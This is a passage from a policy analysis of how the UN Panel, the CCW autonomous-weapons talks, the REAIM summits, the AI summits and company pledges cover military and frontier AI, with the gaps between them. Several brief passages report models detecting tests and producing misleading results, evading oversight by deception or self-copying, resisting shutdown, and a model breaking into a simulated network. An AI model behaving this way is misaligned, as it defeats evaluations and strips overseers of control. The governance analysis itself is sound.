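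The adopted wording excludes less than GPD feared, at least as written. A face-recognition system that a company sells to both shops and armies is not "artificial intelligence for military purposes" when a shop uses it, so the Panel can study that use. The same is true of a general-purpose chatbot. The greater risk is that the Panel avoids borderline subjects. Its 40 members publish by broad consensus, and a member who thinks a topic is too close to military affairs can cite the preamble to object.

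GPD did not make the limit to non-military uses a priority. Its closing recommendations concerned the selection of the Panel, the role of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue and links with the UN's human rights system. The Group of 77 and China told negotiators that it could not support the draft, but for reasons other than the limit. It wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and a leading role for governments.

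### Appointing the Panel

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote. The Trump administration did not ask for one, although it was willing to oppose a minor text alone at the same meeting. It called a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and the United States was the only country to vote against.

The United States changed course when the Assembly voted on the Panel's members. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and argued that the UN should not dictate how countries govern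 AI.

This was an objection to UN involvement in civilian AI. Leaving out military uses may have helped the resolution pass in 2025, but it did not secure lasting American support for the Panel. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless serve on it, as do two from China and one from Russia. Members serve in a personal capacity.

### What the Panel has covered

The Panel had less than five months to write its first report. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They described the work to the Assembly on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members had split into seven working groups, including one on "security, systems and environmental implications". Ressa warned that 40 scientists who have to agree tend to settle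 near the centre, and told governments to treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, discusses several of the gravest dangers of AI even though it covers only non-military uses. Its executive summary warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that criminals and other bad actors have already used AI to assist cyberattacks, and that advanced models may allow novices to misuse biotechnology. It also reports, as a concern about loss of control, that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. This could make an evaluation useless whether a company or an army ordered it.

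The summary describes attackers as criminals, "bad actors" and "novice private actors". It does not mention armed forces, and it treats misuse of biotechnology as something private individuals might attempt, not as part of a state's weapons programme. The Panel can therefore study the abilities that make a model dangerous, but it describes only some of the people who might use them.

Governments have adapted their requests to the non-military limit. At the June briefing, the EU suggested nine topics for the Panel's thematic briefs, the shorter papers it may issue between annual reports. They included AI and cybersecurity, and the "malicious use of AI by non-state actors". The second topic leaves out all misuse by governments, which is more than the resolution requires, since governments can also misuse AI outside the military.

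Military matters are also hard to separate from the Panel's findings on who controls AI. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Computing power on that scale matters to militaries as well as companies, but the Panel can discuss only its civilian consequences.

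The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The short timetable explains some of the omissions in the preliminary report, so it is too early to say how strictly the Panel will keep to non-military uses when it has more time.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

Governments and other participants met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue, co-chaired by Estonia and El Salvador. Resolution 79/325 allows the Dialogue up to two days a year and lists seven subjects for it, none of them specifically about security between states. The subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, shortages of skills and computing power, and open-source software.

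The co-chairs choose the main topics from that field. El Salvador told the Assembly in June that the discussions would cover the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, the safety and reliability of systems, and human rights. The Panel's report was to be the evidence for these discussions.

The formal result of the two days of speeches and thematic sessions is a summary by the co-chairs. This format cannot produce negotiated rules, and the resolution did not intend it to. Because governments do not have to approve the summary line by line, it is quick to write but easy to contest. Within months, governments were arguing over how Russia had quoted the summary from Geneva.

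### The vote of November 2026

In autumn 2026, Russia proposed a resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee for economic and financial matters. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft leaves out military AI. It would have the Assembly recognise the UN as a convener of talks on how civilian AI can help development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release.

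The committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Kommersant and *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, give the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The supporters were a minority of the UN's 193 members, but the draft passed because abstentions do not count as votes cast.

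Russia presented the draft as a way for governments to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and to confirm their support. The 13-point text includes a passage on human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which Western governments would normally welcome. It also calls for transferring technology to developing countries and strengthening "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own digital infrastructure and data.

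The opponents' reported objections were about procedure and favoured technologies:

- **United States:** the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- **European Union:** Ireland, speaking for the bloc, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It was also an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun.
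- **Canada, Australia and New Zealand:** their concerns were mainly procedural.
- **United Kingdom:** the vote showed that the text did not have consensus.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. None of the reported objections concerned the limit to non-military uses, which Russia had accepted in its own draft.

RAPSI's account, which relies on the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, helps explain the complaints. During the negotiations, other governments accused Russia of creating a parallel process, quoting the Geneva co-chairs' summary selectively and paying too much attention to open-source technology, whose code anyone may use and change. Chumakov said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. The American objection about particular technologies probably concerned open source, at least in part.

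Open-source software and open AI models were already on the Dialogue's agenda. The co-facilitators had added them in Rev 3, the draft that first applied the military limit to the resolution itself, and the Assembly had adopted the agenda without a vote in 2025. A year later, many of the governments that had agreed to discuss open models refused to endorse a text that they thought promoted them.

The procedural complaint also had some basis. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are supposed to lead the consultations on common understandings about AI governance. A separate resolution in 2026 could settle some of the language before those consultations start. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Russia denied any duplication.

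Chumakov explained the result differently, saying that some governments did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries or to express concern that a few companies and states control the technology. Kommersant reports that he accused Western states of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Cuba told the committee that it also wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making the rules. Their concern is reasonable given the Panel's figures on computing power, but it does not show that the procedural objections were insincere. Zambia, which might have been expected to support a text about developing countries, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

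Divided votes were common in the committee that week, with 12 of the 13 texts it approved going to a recorded vote. The United States opposed one on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran, but it passed by 179 votes to 3. Another, on international trade, passed by 134 to 3. The AI draft met far more opposition, from most of the world's rich democracies.

Excluding military uses had removed one source of disagreement, but governments still disagreed about open-source models, technology transfer and who should run the next round of talks. The Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in plenary in December 2026. The outcome is unlikely to differ from the committee's, because the same states sit in both.

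### What the Compact's review could change

Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. They will have the Panel's first comprehensive report and the results of the second Dialogue, which is to take place in New York that year. In paragraph 12 of resolution 79/325, the Assembly decided that it "may" consider at the review whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue.

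Drafts up to Rev 2 provided that the Assembly "shall" review the two bodies, but the adopted text does not require a review. This change helps those who want to keep the limit to non-military uses. The resolution has no expiry date, and the Panel members appointed in February 2026 serve for three years, so the Panel will probably continue under the present limit if governments cannot agree on a change.

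The Assembly could clarify the limit without removing it, by stating that the Panel may assess any general-purpose model, including one that armed forces also use, as long as it does not examine military operations. This would address most of GPD's concern about dual-use systems. Governments could also treat the two bodies differently, since a scientific assessment of military AI commits them to less than a diplomatic discussion of it. Or they could return to wording like that of Rev 3, which would keep military AI out of the resolution but give the Panel more freedom to choose its topics.

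Removing the limit altogether would be much harder. The Assembly can depart from an earlier resolution, and normally needs only a simple majority to do so. But the review covers the Compact, which is itself non-military, so opponents could argue that military AI belongs elsewhere. They could point to the main text of the Pact for the Future, which addresses it and which governments are due to review a year later, in the 83rd session.

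A new mandate passed by a narrow majority might also achieve little. The Panel synthesises existing research and has no power to demand documents. Governments and their contractors hold most information about military AI, and they would be unlikely to share it with the Panel if those governments had voted against the mandate.

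## Separate talks on military AI, 2013 to 2026

Diplomats discuss military AI in disarmament committees, at summits and through a research institute, and defenders of the exclusions usually point to these discussions. Only the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have the task of drafting rules, and they cover a single class of weapon. In the other forums, participants exchange views or issue voluntary guidelines.

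This defence was even weaker in March 2024, when negotiators settled the scope of the Council of Europe treaty. The General Assembly did not take up military AI until its session that autumn. Before then, according to UNODA, governments had discussed it mostly in smaller groups outside the UN.

### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

The CCW, which dates from 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It consists of a framework and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they became standard military equipment, which shows that the parties can regulate a technology early. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

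The parties agreed in 2013 to start discussing lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. Despite its name, the group is open to diplomats from every party. Its main product for many years was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles are not binding, and the parties could not agree at a review conference in 2021 to open negotiations.

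In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed text, binding or not. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, whose diplomats chaired the talks. The parties asked for a result before the end of 2025 if possible. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

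The group collected its draft elements in a document that it revised from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself fits this description.

Much military AI falls outside the draft description of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). If an army's software analyses intercepted phone calls and gives an officer a list of people to bomb, the officer still chooses the target, if only by pressing a button. The description also leaves out a general-purpose model that drafts battle plans or searches an enemy's computer network for weaknesses. A bracketed phrase, not yet agreed, would further limit the draft elements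 to the CCW's scope of conventional weapons in armed conflict. Police forces could then use the same technology in peacetime without being covered by the rules.

In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rolling text. A year later, more than 70 countries took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, whose researchers are linked to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

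### The Seventh Review Conference

On 23 October 2026, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the coming review conference, circulated a draft mandate proposing that the parties negotiate a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had wanted to go faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the bloc of seven pushing for a treaty consisted of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

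The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but by midweek a clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the campaign's count of that support at 98 states. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

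The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons. The majority answered that the drafters of that law were not thinking of machines when they wrote its rules on choosing targets.

The text weakened in closed meetings over the last two days. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter *Spoiler Alert* covers the talks and who favours a treaty, reconstructed the changes. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in brackets, and one suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate. The rest happened between Friday afternoon and early Saturday, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

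| Stage | What states would do | A binding treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Yes, though nobody seemed sure what the term meant |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol, then on an instrument with "binding and non-binding" parts | First yes, then presumably, then undecided |
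| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Undecided |

By two o'clock the majority had made its largest concession, dropping the promise of a treaty from the text. Russia still rejected the text. Its delegation reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

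The change of verb attracted the most attention, but a mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" an international convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a binding treaty. But the CCW mandate refers only to "an instrument" rather than a convention, so any party can argue in 2028 that a statement of good practice would fulfil it.

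The other deletion is odd, because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The experts may still propose a ban on some autonomous weapons, but a government that opposes one can now point out that the parties deleted those words.

Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to Russia's opposition, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both Russia and the United States. The two accounts are compatible because the United States opposed a mandate for binding rules, and Russia objected to what remained after that mandate was dropped.

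### Step forward or empty agreement

Under the new mandate, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended this as a significant step forward. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry said the result showed progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. It blamed the consensus rule for the lack of a binding mandate, which most states had wanted, and acknowledged that the main work lay ahead.

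The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

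The Swiss argument has some merit, because the 2023 mandate let the group write only elements of an instrument, while the new one requires it to write the whole instrument by a fixed date. The result was still a defeat compared with what most parties had asked for. It also postpones the decision about legal form to a meeting where the same consensus rule will apply, and neither Russia nor the United States gave any sign in November that it would accept binding rules in 2028.

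Løvold concludes that governments that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments dissatisfied with the convention have done this before, negotiating separate bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either ban. All three belong to the CCW, but they would probably stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, at least at first. Supporters of a ban would have to hope that it changed the conduct of armies whose governments had not accepted it.

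### Military AI in the First Committee

The CCW talks leave out most military uses of AI. In 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands brought the broader subject to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which includes all 193 member states. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/239, that December by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against.

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) covers AI capabilities "applied in the military domain" at every stage from pre-design to decommissioning, including sale and procurement. It "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", the reverse of the Assembly's civilian texts, which exclude military AI. The preamble mentions the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for starting a conflict and the spread of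 the technology to armed groups, as well as possible benefits such as better protection of civilians.

Resolution 79/239 does not exclude autonomous weapons. Its preamble refers to AI in weapons and weapon systems, and welcomes the progress of the CCW expert group. Only paragraph 7 separates the two sets of talks, by giving the Secretary-General's report a "specific focus" on areas other than autonomous weapons. Governments could still raise autonomous weapons in the views they submitted for the report. The preamble also calls for "complementarity" between the two sets of talks. Dividing the work this way is sensible because targeting software that falls outside the CCW's description of a weapon can be discussed in the First Committee.

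The resolution commits governments to little. It affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, but mostly "encourages" states to assess the technology and exchange views. The only firm results were a place on the next year's agenda and a report in which the Secretary-General was to summarise governments' views and catalogue existing proposals for rules.

A second resolution, in December 2025, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe the UN discussions as adding a new forum on international norms for military AI. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution with the support of 171 states, according to Nguyen's (2026) article on the South Korean government's website, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The resolution provides for a "structured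 dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

In two years the Assembly has gone from requesting a report to planning regular talks. Such talks can produce agreement even without a negotiating mandate. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' conduct in cyberspace, which diplomats still cite. But voluntary norms are the most the dialogue could produce as currently described, and governments would need another decision before they could negotiate anything binding.

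The UN now has a dialogue on civilian AI and is planning another on military AI. The two have different sponsors and largely different diplomats, and each follows from a resolution that excludes the other's field.

### The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

Each year since 2023, the First Committee has also voted on an Austrian-led resolution about lethal autonomous weapons. In the 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly would call on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The committee approved the draft by 156 votes to 5, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

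Support for the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons rose to 163 votes on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign could find only 98 governments that supported a treaty or were open to one. Some of the 163 states are not parties to the CCW and so had no say in Geneva.

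A majority in the Assembly could convene its own negotiating conference, as one did on nuclear weapons in 2016, and no state could veto that decision. The 2025 text instead directed governments back to the CCW. Many governments evidently still preferred a forum that includes the major military powers, even though those powers can block its decisions.

### The REAIM summits

South Korea and the Netherlands began their work on military AI outside the UN. In February 2023 they held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The summits bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and end with a non-binding document that governments may endorse.

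| Summit | Document | Governments endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The call from The Hague was general enough for nearly all the governments there to endorse. They agreed that military AI mattered, that people should remain responsible for its use and that countries should develop national policies on it. Israel took part but did not endorse the call, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

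The Seoul document went further. Its supporters agreed to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to prevent AI from helping states or armed groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. This is one of the main fears about frontier models, but few other texts on military AI mention it. The document does not explain how governments would prevent such help, and China did not endorse the document.

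At A Coruña in Spain, governments considered about twenty principles on subjects such as clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The United States joined China in not supporting them. The two countries with the most advanced AI had withdrawn their support one after the other as the documents became more specific. Some of the drop in the number of supporting countries may reflect uncertainty about American policy rather than the content of the text, since many allies had followed Washington's lead at the earlier summits.

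REAIM has no permanent membership and no way of checking what its supporters do. Its main achievement so far may be the First Committee process, which the same two governments started after hosting the summits.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the summit in The Hague. It published a revised version that November, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Most were American allies and partners. China and Russia had not endorsed it.

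The declaration calls on armed forces to give each system a clear purpose, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life and put senior officials in charge of the riskiest applications. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour in a deployed system and switch the system off. The first version included a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the American drafters left it out of the revised one.

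The State Department's explanation of the declaration interpreted military AI broadly enough to include payroll and recruitment software, as well as systems that collect and combine intelligence data. An army that followed the declaration would therefore test far more of its AI than any rule on autonomous weapons would require.

The declaration is not binding and has no secretariat, so it relies on American effort to keep it going. The Biden administration brought the endorsing states together in March 2024 and organised working groups. The declaration's standing under President Trump is unclear. In February 2026 his administration declined to endorse a voluntary text at A Coruña, but in November its diplomats still argued for voluntary norms on autonomous weapons, the approach the declaration takes. The other governments can keep their promises whatever Washington does, but the declaration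 does not require them to report, so lapses could go unnoticed.

### The UN disarmament institute

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva studies arms control and brings officials together informally. In the summer of 2026 it set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all funded the centre, according to Robin Geiss, the institute's head, quoted in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). None of the other initiatives outside the General Assembly and the CCW has the support of all five.

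That support is easier to give because the institute cannot commit governments to anything. A country can pay for research and still vote against every proposal that results. Even so, the funding gives the institute a chance to bring together American, Chinese and Russian experts after two of the three countries stopped endorsing the REAIM texts and the third never did.

The centre announced three initiatives in October 2026:

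- **A forum on military AI** for participants from every relevant sector and region. Geiss was vague about what it would do.
- **A framework for industry**, with voluntary guidelines for companies that help to build military AI. The institute planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors.
- **Work on armed groups**, which Geiss said were already using AI to plan and carry out operations.

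The framework for industry matters most for frontier AI. Geiss argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military systems are "reliable, predictable" and able to operate within international law. The CCW and the summits mainly concern what armies and governments should do.

### Frontier models, loss of control and intelligence agencies

None of these forums has a mandate to negotiate rules on how companies train frontier models, on loss of control or on intelligence agencies' use of AI. Some can discuss parts of each subject:

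| Forum | Training of frontier models | Loss of control | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | No | Only human control over a weapon | No |
| First Committee dialogue | Only for military applications | Not named, but governments could raise it | Military intelligence, probably |
| REAIM | Only for military applications | Human control over nuclear decisions | Not specifically |
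| Political Declaration | Testing of military systems | Ability to switch off deployed systems | Armed forces' intelligence data |
| UNIDIR centre | Voluntary guidance for military suppliers | Research and discussion | Not specifically |

The First Committee comes closest to covering training, because its 2024 resolution applies to the life cycle from before the design stage. If a defence ministry orders a model, that model's training is plainly within scope. But companies train frontier models mainly for civilian customers. If a company finishes a general-purpose model in January and an army begins using it in June, one diplomat could argue in June that the training had become part of a military life cycle, and another could reply that it was civilian work, which the resolution does not cover. In January, when safety testing would be most useful, only the second argument is available because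 no army is using the model yet.

Loss of control is different from the lack of human control that diplomats discuss in the CCW, though the two are easy to confuse. A drone that attacks a vehicle without anyone's approval may still be doing what its commander sent it to do, and the commander may be able to call it back. An AI system with no weapon attached could resist its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. A treaty requiring a person to approve every attack would address the drone but not the system that resists its developers.

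The Political Declaration's provision on switching systems off is more relevant, but it concerns systems that armed forces have already deployed, and it depends on the switch working. Geiss raised the harder problem when he discussed AI's spread through warning systems and intelligence gathering. He said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". The UNIDIR centre can study that question and publish its findings, but it can't require laboratories or armies to show it their systems.

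Intelligence agencies have received the least attention. Resolution 79/239 refers to systems that "support military operations", which would cover an army's analysis of satellite pictures. The phrase would be hard to apply to a civilian agency that monitors its own population or intercepts foreign messages for diplomatic purposes. A government can defend leaving national defence out of a civilian treaty by pointing to the talks in the First Committee, however modest they are. No comparable forum exists for national security outside the armed forces.

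## Which risks of frontier AI the existing mandates leave out

The existing mandates leave out more than intelligence agencies. Suppose a company trains a frontier model, uses it for its own research and then sells it to the public, an intelligence agency and an army. The army uses its copy to choose targets, and one day that copy resists attempts to shut it down. Weapons are involved only when the army chooses targets. Yet the sale to the public is the only event that would clearly trigger binding international rules.

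Besides the treaties and UN talks, governments have made promises about frontier AI at a series of AI summits, where companies also made commitments.

### The AI summits and the companies' commitments

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

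The declaration does not mention armed forces, defence, weapons or national security. It does not exclude them either, so governments could discuss military AI at a later summit without changing any mandate. But the declaration creates no duties for companies or armies, so the lack of an exclusion has not constrained governments.

A smaller group at Bletchley did discuss national security. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed to work together on testing new models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks", according to a UK government statement (2023). China was not part of this group. The national security risks were threats that a model might pose to a country, not what the country's own security services might do with the model.

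At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: a model that helps "malicious actors" to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. A model could evade oversight in an army as easily as in a company. But the weapons example is about people whom governments already regard as enemies or criminals, and few governments would include their own armed forces among them.

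Later summits moved away from extreme risks. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. Britain declined to sign it, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. Military AI had its own document in Paris, a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI, which about two dozen governments endorsed. The 2026 summit, in New Delhi, had seven themes, including skills, science and trusted AI, but no military theme.

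Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models, including misuse by "bad actors", and to state which risks it would consider intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme cases, companies had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the level they considered intolerable.

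These commitments cover a model's development as well as its release, so they apply earlier than most of the treaties do. They do not mention military use, so a company could keep all of them and still sell its model to an army for any purpose. Companies are also supposed to take advice on their thresholds from "home governments as appropriate", so a government that wants to buy a model may be advising the company on how much risk to accept.

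Some companies limit military use in their own policies, but they can withdraw those limits at will. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. A year later, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### Six steps, five sets of texts

This section assesses what each text covers in the best case. It assumes that the Council of Europe treaty is in force, and that an AI company's home country has ratified it and declared that it will apply the treaty fully to private companies. Actual coverage is much more limited because the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, have not ratified the treaty.

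| Step | Council of Europe treaty | UN Panel and Dialogue | CCW and First Committee | AI summits | Companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly outside until release | Yes | First Committee, if the training is for a military application | Yes | Yes |
| Use inside the company | Unclear, perhaps outside | Yes | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Sale to the public | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
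| Cyber operations by an intelligence agency | State may exempt them | Unclear; no if the purpose is military | First Committee, if they support military operations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Planning and targeting by an army | Excluded | Excluded | First Committee, yes; CCW, only weapons that select targets themselves | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control at a military site | Excluded | Excluded | First Committee could discuss it | Loss of control in general | Tests before delivery, but little afterwards |

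A "yes" means different things in different parts of this table. In the first column, it means a government has legal duties. In the second, it means scientists may write about a subject and diplomats may discuss it. For the summits or the companies, it means they have made a promise that nobody can enforce.

The Council of Europe treaty, the UN bodies, the summits and the companies' commitments all cover the sale of frontier models to the public. Fewer of them cover the same model when it is sold to other customers. For military use, the UN General Assembly's First Committee is almost the only forum left.

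### Models that never reach the public

The phrase "not yet made available for use" in the Council of Europe treaty's research clause suits a model that spends a few months in the laboratory and then goes on sale, but companies may not follow that pattern much longer.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

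A developer can use a model internally for a long time. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mills also links unreleased models to some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training.

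Whether the treaty would apply to such a model depends on what "made available" means. A human rights lawyer could argue that a model is available once thousands of employees use it every day, and that the company is no longer just researching it. The company could reply that "made available" implies supplying the model to someone else, and that its staff are still studying it. Both readings are reasonable. Under the company's reading, the treaty would not cover the model while it was used only inside the company, except where testing threatened people's rights.

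The difficulty grows if companies sell a model's results instead of the model itself. Mills describes the idea of keeping the strongest systems inside the leading companies and giving outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business. A hospital might then buy a drug design from a model that its doctors could never query. EU law partly addresses this case. According to the AI Act's preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The treaty has no comparable test.

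The widest gap would open if a company judged a model too dangerous to release to the public but let its own government's armed forces use it. The company could describe its internal work as research, and supplying the armed forces would count as national defence, which the treaty excludes. An ordinary model's earlier design and testing come under the treaty when the model is sold to the public, but this model would have no public sale. The company's decision to withhold the model for safety could therefore leave the most capable model in the country subject to the fewest international rules.

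A government could avoid that outcome by regulating internal models under its own law, but other governments would have no treaty right to ask about those models.

### Cyber operations by an intelligence agency

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

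A model that can break into computer systems could help a company find holes in its own defences, a criminal gang steal data, or an intelligence agency get into a foreign ministry. The model's ability is the same in each case, but whether the international texts cover it depends on who is using it and why.

Governments have done the most about hacking by criminal gangs. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention and the newer UN one both require states to make hacking a crime. But they define the offence as breaking in "without right", and an agency acting on its own government's authority generally has that right under its own law. The cybercrime treaties therefore do little to restrain state agencies, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty lets a government exempt an agency's work on national security grounds. The UN Panel may describe what an AI model can do, but it would have a weaker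 basis for describing what a military intelligence service had done with it.

If the agency discovers that the model can attack power stations, other users may be able to use it the same way, and the company would want to know so that it could improve its safeguards. But the agency has a reason to keep quiet, because its targets will repair any weakness that is made public. None of the AI texts in the table would require the agency to tell anyone.

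### The Pentagon and Anthropic

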